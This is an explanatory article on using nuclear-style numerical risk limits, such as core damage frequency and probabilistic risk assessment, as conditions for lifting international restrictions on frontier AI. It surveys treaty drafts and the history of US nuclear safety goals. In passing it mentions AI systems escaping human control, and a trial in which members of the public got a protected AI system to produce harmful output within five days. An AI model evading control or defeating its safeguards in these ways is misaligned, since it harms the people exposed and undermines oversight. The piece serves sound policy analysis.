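# Numerical risk limits from nuclear and industrial safety as conditions for lifting AI restrictions

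## What a numerical condition for lifting AI restrictions would be

Regulators of hazardous industries often state in numbers how much risk they will tolerate. A common figure in nuclear power is one accident that badly damages the reactor's fuel per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation authorities use similar figures for crashes, and chemical safety authorities use them for deaths near a plant. Several researchers and campaigners now propose international agreements to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of these proposals envisage an end to the restrictions, so the agreement needs a rule for when to loosen or lift its limits.

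A numerical lift condition would be a clause that loosens or ends an AI restriction once a risk threshold is met, meaning a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In an invented example, the parties may double the permitted scale of AI training once an agreed body estimates that the yearly probability of an AI accident with more than a million deaths is below one in 100,000. As of early October 2026, no known official text contained such a clause. The conditions proposed so far are stated in words rather than numbers.

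### Conditions proposed so far

The best-known wording comes from a statement released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. One could attach a number to either half of the condition,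 e.g. 90% of surveyed researchers or 60% of voters, but that number would measure agreement and only indirectly measure risk. The signatories name no share and do not define whose opinion counts as scientific.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used in training) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft gives no such figures for lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls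 on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. They add that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power first.

If nobody can agree that these things have come about, the restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues continue. The agreement has unlimited duration, a review conference meets every three years, and amendments need consensus in an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which also has unlimited duration but spreads the power over the training limits more widely. Its Director-General can change the limits immediately, for thirty days, where inaction poses a security risk. After that, the change needs approval from a fifteen-member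 council, which decides by majority vote if it reaches no consensus within 24 hours. The drafters call many of their figures guesses.

Scher and colleagues use a risk number to argue for starting the halt. They hold that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and point out that governments impose strict measures on nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. Taken literally, the comparison suggests a tolerable probability below one in a thousand. They do not propose that figure, or any other, as the point at which the halt could end.

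Legislators have so far proposed lifting AI restrictions once a new regulator or law is in place. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and review processes for models. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Both conditions are easy to check, but a weak regulator or law would satisfy them as well as a strong one.

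The European examples are less useful here. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers backed a ban proposed by MP Alex Sobel, but the government declined to support it. The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that includes a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, but The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* mentions no condition for ending such an agreement.

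### How Finke compares the options

The most systematic treatment is by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign a cap on training computation and raise it in steps. He surveyed the exit clauses of eight treaties or treaty families, including the START arms reductions, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None names criteria that would void the treaty entirely once met. Their exits depend on set dates or periods, or on a party's own judgement. START ran for 15 years with an option to extend; the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party give two years' notice without reasons after about 14 years; the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events". On this evidence, a lift condition based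 on the measured state of a hazard would be new among treaties that deal with dangers of comparable size.

Finke judges each type of condition on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the parties have really dealt with the risk, even when companies work to satisfy the wording and opponents work to block it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is a state's freedom to act on a changed assessment, and precedent is a record of success in earlier agreements. He ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His grades are as follows.

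| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lift condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
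| Conditions specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

These are one author's qualitative judgements, without a scoring rule, and they are not entirely consistent: Finke's text rates precedent for an agreement with no lift condition as low, where his table has medium. The row that matters most here is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It includes the nearest thing in the paper to a numerical risk condition. A council of experts would estimate the likelihood of catastrophe, e.g. human extinction within 25 years, with the agreement in force and without it, and the comparison would decide whether to end the agreement. (As Finke words the rule, the agreement ends if the likelihood is substantially lower with it than without it. The sensible rule must be the reverse, since a large difference means that the restrictions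 are still doing their work.)

Finke sees two obstacles. A government might weigh the dangers differently from the council, for example by caring more about mass unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, and governments together might be more or less cautious than the experts. In either case, governments would feel that the council's estimate constrained their sovereignty. The medium grade for verifiability also looks generous for this variant alone, because the same row covers laboratory tests and mathematical proofs, which outsiders can at least repeat, unlike a council's judgement about the next 25 years.

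An incident count would be easier to verify. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wants the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A low count while a cap is in place is also weak evidence about what would happen without it.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research and left binding limits to a later protocol, except that Finke would impose the limits first and settle the conditions afterwards.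 Scher and colleagues want preparations for a halt of possibly decades. In their draft, the restrictions stay in place if the parties fail to agree, so a numerical condition would have to be met before anything changed. Under Finke's plan, a failure to agree can end the restrictions, and those who want to keep them would need the number to justify an extension.

### The vocabulary of risk numbers

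A frequency is the number of events per unit of time or exposure, and a probability is the chance, from zero to one, that a stated event happens in a stated period. Suppose 100 reactors each have a core damage frequency (the estimated number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor-year) of one in 10,000. The expected number of such accidents across all 100 is 0.01 a year, or 0.4 over 40 years. The probability of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. People confuse the two figures because they are nearly equal for rare events over short periods.

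A deeper difference is where the numbers come from. Engineers can observe how often pumps fail and calculate risks from that. The 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues discuss is for a single event with no past cases, so it can only be a degree of belief. It also has no time period, unlike the nuclear figures they set beside it. Spread evenly over 25 years, a 10% probability is about 0.42% a year, or one in 240. Spread over a century, it is about a quarter of that.

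It also matters whether the limit applies per system or per year. A treaty might permit each new AI system a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If companies release 50 such systems a year and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about one in 200, and it rises with every additional release. A yearly limit on the total risk avoids this, but somebody must then divide the allowance among companies and countries.

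Individual risk is one person's yearly probability of being killed by the hazard. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. If each of eight billion people faces an individual risk of one in a million a year, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths every year, or a one in a million chance each year that everybody dies at once. These two cases would count as equally safe under a limit on individual risk alone.

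Regulators also distinguish a limit, which nobody may exceed without consequences, from an aim, which guides decisions without binding any particular operator. The US nuclear safety goals began as aims. A lift condition has to work more like a limit, because a legal obligation changes when the estimate crosses the threshold. Near that threshold, a small difference in the estimate has large consequences for everyone with money or security at stake.

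Finally, a capability threshold is a limit stated as what an AI system can do, such as replicating itself without human help or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. It is a surrogate measure for risk, meaning one that is easier to estimate than the final harm. Risk also depends on safeguards, on who has access and on how well others can defend themselves. A cap on training computation is one step further removed from risk, since computation is a surrogate for capability. Finke thinks that restrictions on capabilities might need no lift condition, because they would bind only dangerous systems, but he notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that withstands companies' attempts to get around them.

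### How safe is safe enough

This leaves open what the number should be. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to find one in the *Science* article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. His question is now known as "how safe is safe enough?". Starr assumed that society reaches a rough balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, we can infer from accident records what risks people will accept. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money, and compared activities such as hunting, smoking, driving, flying and using electric power. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that the acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may carry about eight times the risk.

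In this article and later work, Starr took two reference points from mortality statistics. The upper bound was the death rate from disease, about one in a million per hour, or close to one in 100 a year. The lower bound, below which people give a risk little attention, was the death rate from natural hazards such as floods and lightning, about one in a million a year. The bounds differ by a factor of 10,000, so the figure chosen between them must depend on the benefit and on whether people have a choice about the risk.

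Critics doubted the premise that people consent to the risks they live with. In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly and found that they considered many existing risks too high. Starr's method is also difficult to apply to AI because it needs a long record of accidents and benefits, and society has had no chance to reach a balance by trial and error over a catastrophe that can happen only once. His distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk applies more easily, since most people exposed to an AI catastrophe would have had no part in deciding to build the system.

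### Choosing the number and showing that it is met

A numerical condition for lifting AI restrictions raises the question of who may choose the number. Starr would infer it from the public's past behaviour. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that ends only when both scientists and the public agree. Scher and colleagues give the decision to the United States and China first, and Finke gives it to the signatory states, acting on a proposal from their new organisation. Experts can help estimate a risk, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. In Finke's scenario, NATO and China sign, but the danger also falls on people in states that had no vote on the number.

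Someone must also be able to show that the number has been met. Doing this by direct observation is slow. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 10,000 years of operation, one needs about 30,000 years of operation without an occurrence (in general, about three divided by the target frequency). Industries with many identical machines can accumulate that much experience. Otherwise the evidence has to come from models, tests and judgement, and test results can be misleading. Finke recounts a trial in which people with good incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output on ten test cases, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

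A figure can also pass only one of these tests. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, but what that limit means for safety changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued for three years, a run at the limit would produce capabilities that take 27 times as much computation today. This is one reason their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

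## The US nuclear safety goals and the core damage limit

American nuclear regulators spent much of the 1980s choosing a numerical risk limit and finding a way to show that a plant meets it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but left the meaning of that phrase to the regulator, first the Atomic Energy Commission and since the mid-1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Regulators at first had no way to calculate how likely a serious accident was, so they made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, which engineers call defense in depth. A method for calculating the risk of a whole plant came only in October 1975, with the NRC's Reactor Safety Study.

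### How the Commission chose its goals

Some proposals for a numerical limit are older than the method. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning one that exceeds the radiation doses in the reactor siting rules, should happen less than once per million reactor-years. Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews the regulator's work, proposed the same figure to Congress but defined a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. A plant could meet the second version and still exceed the dose limits far more often than once in a million years. Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts this history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (August 2025).

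Within two months of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the advisory committee asked the NRC to consider numerical goals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also wanted the agency to explain how safe it thought reactors should be. The committee's trial proposal of 1980 set an upper limit for each risk that no plant should exceed, and a lower goal. It would also have required operators to make further improvements that cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death avoided.

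The committee's goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. It chose this figure partly because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures are so hard to analyse that it doubted anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melting core leads to a large release. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, arrived at the same figure because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only about once in several decades across all the plants it expected the country to have. At one per 10,000 reactor-years, 250 reactors would have one about every 40 years. Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of one per 100 million, so his two figures again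 differed by a factor of 10,000.

The NRC published a draft policy in 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and issued the final policy statement in August 1986. It contains two safety goals in words:

- Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants.
- The risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of viable competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks in society.

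Analysts can check these goals against two quantitative health objectives. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The Commission considered 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so it did not regard 0.1% as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

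The cancer objective does not limit societal risk, although it appears to. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the percentage does not depend on how many people live nearby. A plant beside a city can therefore meet the objective as easily as one in a desert, even though an accident near the city would kill many more people. The health objectives also leave out contaminated land and other economic damage. NRC staff raised this subject in 1997 and 2000, citing Chernobyl, and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2013, the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance rather than pursue a new policy on property damage.

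The 1983 version excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would be harder to defend, given the share of malicious incidents in the database that Finke cites.

### What 0.1% comes to

Analysts need absolute figures to compare a plant with these percentages. Appendix D of the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, published in December 2007, calculates them. Americans had a risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year of dying in an accident, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million.

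In a community of 10,000 people, about 20 would die of cancer each year at that rate. The objective allows a nearby plant to add one such death every 50 years on average. Nobody could detect an increase that small in the community's health records, so the evidence that a plant meets the objective has to come from a model.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way to calculate accident frequency by combining the probabilities of initiating events and component failures along modelled accident paths. In a full assessment of a reactor, analysts first calculate how often each sequence of failures leads to core damage, and then whether the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, will hold. Next they estimate how much radioactive material escapes, and finally how it affects the surrounding population. The calculations become slower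 and less certain at each step.

The first step uses event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something that goes wrong and branches at each safety system that should respond. In an invented example, a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. Its control rods, which stop the chain reaction, fail once in 100,000 demands. If the rods work, two emergency pumps start, and either one can cool the core alone. If both pumps fail, the operators try to connect a backup water supply, and they fail one time in ten. The last two columns give the number of events per million reactor-years under two assumptions about the pumps.

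| Control rods | Emergency pumps | Backup supply | Result | Independent pump failures | A tenth of pump failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | At least one works | Not needed | No damage | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Work | Both fail | Works | No damage | 9 | 97 |
| Work | Both fail | Fails | Core damage | 1 | 11 |
| Fail | Not relevant | Not relevant | Core damage | 1 | 1 |

The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the last two rows. It is 2 per million reactor-years if the pumps fail independently and 12 per million if they do not.

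The figure for the pumps comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and traces its possible causes. Pump A fails if its motor breaks, its power supply fails, or a valve sticks. Analysts add the probabilities of these causes, which is accurate enough when all of them are small. The pumping system fails only if pumps A and B both fail, so analysts multiply their probabilities of failure, provided the failures are independent. If each pump fails once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000.

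Two pumps of the same make in the same room are rarely independent, because a flood, a bad batch of parts or the same maintenance error can disable both. Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures, or one per 1,000 demands, have a shared cause of this kind. The other failures coincide by chance with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total probability that both pumps fail is then 0.001081, about eleven times the figure for independent pumps. A third identical pump would prevent almost all of the chance coincidences but none of the shared failures, so the probability of losing every pump would still be about one in 1,000.

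The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed share of common failures, which is much harder to measure than the reliability of one pump. It also depends on whether the analysts have included the important accidents. In its 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC acknowledged that experts had been less aware of common failures at the time of the Reactor Safety Study. Experts had since learned of other accident paths from experience, including one that begins when seals fail on the reactor's coolant pumps. They had also learned of new ways for operators to recover during an accident, so a more complete analysis does not always give a higher risk estimate.

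Critics have focused on what such assessments leave out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that they consider only damage to the reactor core, although the used fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious health hazard. Even an accurate CDF therefore excludes this risk. The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 that the methods mainly assessed a plant's design and largely left out how well people ran it. The Commission agreed that good operation is vital and that nobody could quantify it in the same way.

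### Why core damage can stand in for deaths

The 1983 trial policy contained a limit of one large-scale core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The Commission dropped it from the final statement in 1986 and promised instead to seek reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident would not happen at an American plant. It also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release. The staff tried to define one for several years. In 1993, they concluded that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop.

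In June 1990 the Commission brought back the core damage figure, calling one in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on accident prevention. A second measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), emerged in the mid-1990s. It counts only major releases that reach the environment before people nearby have time to evacuate, because those are the ones that can cause prompt deaths. The LERF limit is one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

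The NRC appendix connects these two surrogate measures to the health objectives. A person's yearly risk is the sum, over all accident sequences, of how often each sequence happens multiplied by the chance that it kills that person. The appendix simplifies this calculation by assuming that a single worst-case sequence accounts for all the risk. For prompt deaths, the worst case is a large hole in the containment and an early release, before evacuation. Assessments of the Surry plant in Virginia gave an average person within a mile a 3 in 100 chance of dying in such an accident. For cancer, the appendix assumes that every core damage accident leads to a large release after a successful evacuation. An average person within ten miles has a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer from such an accident.

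| Step | Prompt death within one mile | Cancer death within ten miles |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health objective (0.1% of background) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance of death if the worst accident happens | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Limit on the surrogate, per reactor-year | LERF of 1 in 100,000 | CDF of 1 in 10,000 |
| Resulting risk per year | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

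Both results are below the objectives, by a factor of about two for prompt deaths and five for cancer. The argument is sound within its limits, and its assumptions are pessimistic where they should be. For example, the estimate of 4 in 1,000 comes from the high end of a very uncertain range.

The derivation shows only that the two limits are strict enough to meet the health objectives. Under the same assumptions, the objectives would permit a core damage frequency of 5 in 10,000 and a large early release frequency of about 1.7 in 100,000. The familiar core damage limit of one in 10,000 was already in use. It dates from 1980, 27 years before this derivation, and was based on judgements about what engineers could demonstrate and how many accidents the industry could withstand.

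The margins are also smaller on a site with several reactors, because the calculation covers only one. Two neighbouring reactors, each with a LERF of one in 100,000, would expose people within a mile to a risk of 6 in 10 million a year, slightly above the objective. A limit set separately for each AI system would also fail to limit the combined risk from several systems.

### How the NRC uses the numbers

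An operator has to comply with the NRC's regulations, but a reactor's licence does not require it to meet the health objectives or the surrogates. The agency presumes that a plant which follows the regulations provides adequate protection. The goals are used to judge the regulations themselves. The advisory committee thought the rules were good enough if the plants licensed under them, taken as a group, met the goals. In 1990, the Commission noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, but it considered the estimates too uncertain to use as licensing standards. Some other countries make such figures formal limits.

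A PRA produces a range of estimates, and the Commission chose to compare the mean with the objectives. The mean is sensitive to the high end of the range, so this choice would matter a great deal for an AI agreement. If nine experts put a yearly risk at one in a million and a tenth expert puts it at 1%, the median is one in a million but the mean is about one in 1,000.

Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, emphasised that the policy was not a regulation but credited it with shaping the NRC's guidelines on backfits. A backfit is a new safety requirement for an existing plant. If it goes beyond adequate protection, the agency must show a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. A change that lowers CDF by one in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial, and smaller reductions need more argument. The number helps protect operators from expensive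 requirements with little benefit, as well as the public from accidents.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in draft in 1997, is the closest American equivalent to a numerical condition for loosening a restriction. Operators use it when they want to change the terms under which they run a plant, for example to test a pump less often. They calculate how much the change would raise CDF and LERF. An increase in CDF of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small, and the NRC will normally consider it. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must show that the plant's total CDF is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for LERF are ten times lower. If a plant is above the total limits, the NRC expects its operator to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same.

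Under this arrangement, the steps are small and the regulator can usually reverse them. The operator has to make the case for a change, and the old requirement stays in force until the NRC agrees. Reviewers also check that the plant keeps its safety margins and layers of protection, so a favourable number is never enough on its own. An AI agreement could adopt the rules on who makes the case and what reviewers check without much difficulty. Small, reversible steps would be harder to copy, because a decision to permit much more capable AI systems might be neither small nor reversible.

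A yearly average can also hide short periods of much higher risk. A staff paper by the NRC (1998) pointed out that such periods occur, for example, when operators of some reactors lower the coolant level during a shutdown. A plant could spend three days at a hundred times its usual risk without doubling its yearly average. The staff suggested that a separate goal for such periods might be appropriate. The technical standard for PRAs mentioned in the current version of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers reactors operating at power, so shutdowns need separate treatment.

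### The goals after the 2025 order and Part 53

In 2000, the Commission approved a staff plan to write CDF and LERF into the policy statement. A year later, it declined to issue the resulting text and asked for a more thorough revision later. That revision had not appeared by mid-2025, so the 1986 wording was still in force, and CDF and LERF were in separate guidance documents.

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and speed up licensing. The first large result was Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that the NRC (2026) announced on March 25, 2026 and presented as part of its work under the order. The rules took effect on April 29, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) explains that they are optional, so a company can still apply under the older rules. Part 53 does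 not by itself change the 0.1% objectives, which are set out in the separate policy statement.

Part 53 is meant for any type of reactor. In the final rule, the NRC (2026) explains that it wrote the older requirements mainly for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and make up the whole current American fleet. The proposed rule included a "comprehensive risk metric", which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes as a way to support regulation across different technologies. CDF and LERF would need changes to serve this purpose, since the NRC derived them from research on one family of reactors.

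Further changes may make numerical limits more binding. Under the heading of "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for safety assessments, the NRC has proposed formal definitions of the accidents within a plant's design basis and those beyond it. Designers must show that a plant's safety systems can cope with the first group, while the requirements for the second are less demanding. If a fixed frequency separates the two groups, the rules for an accident will depend on its calculated frequency, a use of numbers that the 1986 Commission was careful to avoid. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) also lists a broad proposal on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, with public comments due by August 31, 2026.

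### What made the surrogate possible

CDF works as a proxy for deaths because specialists know what core damage is. In a light-water reactor, the fuel has to overheat badly before large amounts of radioactive material can escape, so nearly every serious reactor accident involves core damage. Analysts can stop at estimating how often it would occur and skip the slower, less certain calculation of who would be harmed.

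They also have an upper bound on the consequences of core damage. A core contains a limited quantity of radioactive material, and decades of research have shown how much of it escapes when a containment fails in various ways. The 3 in 100 and the 4 in 1,000 are based on this knowledge. Without such factors, regulators would know from a CDF of one in 10,000 how often to expect core damage, but they couldn't estimate how many people would die.

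The third requirement is that plants resemble one another. According to the NRC appendix, the surrogates are based on extensive research on severe accidents and many PRAs for light-water reactors, and are meant only for the current generation. They do not apply directly to a molten salt reactor, whose fuel is already liquid in normal operation. For such designs, the NRC endorsed an industry method in 2020 in which developers add up the risks from all the accidents in the licensing basis and compare the total with the health objectives. The limits are still 5 in 10 million for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancer, but developers must calculate the whole chain from the first failure to the dose people receive.

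A capability threshold for AI would need a factor like the 4 in 1,000 to give the chance of a catastrophe once a system has that capability. The factor would vary with access and safeguards, which can both change within months of release. AI also has no equivalent of a core's fixed contents, because people can copy a model and run it in many places at once.

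## Reactor accidents as estimated and as they happened, and Japan's restarts

Whether a reactor meets the NRC's core damage limit is determined by calculation, so the limit is only as reliable as the calculations. The first calculation for a whole plant is more than fifty years old, and reactors have since had enough accidents to test it. As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a major accident was and what harm it would do. His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million.

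### The 1975 estimate

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction, or a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. For the 100 reactors it expected the United States to have by about 1980, the central estimate meant a chance of one in 200 each year.

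The team expected most core melts to kill nobody and to cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. They calculated that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at any of the 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, about the same as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city. They left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether such a risk was acceptable.

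The operating record was too short to produce these figures. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one melt per 67 reactor-years. The estimate was 300 times lower than that, and the difference came entirely from the model. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete. But they had screened thousands of possible accident paths, including some that began with earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, and thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much.

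### The Lewis review

Members of Congress doubted the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group of critics and defenders under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) endorsed fault trees and event trees and urged the NRC to use them more. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. It was certain that the estimate's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small, but could not say by how much.

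In one of the reviewers' examples, Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods at once, they fail together once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

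NRC staff later used an actual failure as a better starting point for their estimate. During a test, operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had discovered that its emergency shutdown system did not work. The staff counted one such failure in 659 reactor-years and assumed it would go unnoticed for two weeks. This gave a probability of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would fail when needed, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure.

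Some of the errors made the estimated risk too high. The team gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done when a fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Other weaknesses made the result less certain without making it clearly too high or too low. For example, the team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, some of which lacked a safety feature that cut the probability of one important type of accident by a factor of ten.

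The reviewers also noted that the team reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. If the factor of five marks the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of high values), the mean is about 1.6 times the median, or one in 12,000. The NRC later chose to compare means with its safety goals, which would make the same analysis look worse.

According to a footnote in the review, Frank von Hippel, one of the seven members, doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the limit set by experience. To meet a numerical lift condition for a rare AI catastrophe, analysts would have to show the same thing about the catastrophe's rate.

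### The partial withdrawal and Three Mile Island

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in a statement its chairman sent to Congress on January 18, 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, but they could still use them to compare designs or requirements. It also supported wider use of PRA wherever the data were good enough.

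In February 1979, NRC Chairman Joseph Hendrie told a House subcommittee that the industry's safety record supported the NRC's approach (*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, 1979). Licensed commercial reactors had by then run for about 440 reactor-years without a core melt. That is weak support, because such a record is compatible with any rate up to about one core melt per 150 reactor-years.

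On March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. Under the team's central estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 440 reactor-years was about 2%. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, it was about 10%. The accident was therefore surprising under the central estimate, but it did not show that the range was wrong.

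The study was more useful for identifying which accidents to worry about. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not reflect this finding. A regulator could have acted on the finding without trusting the figure of one in 20,000.

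Some analysts thought Lewis's group had been too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an Electric Power Research Institute report's conclusion that the error bounds might be too narrow but were not necessarily "greatly understated". The article's comparison with experience includes US Navy reactors. Lewis's group had been unsure whether they could learn much about commercial plants from the roughly 2,000 reactor-years of naval operation.

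### Testing the estimate on the world's reactors

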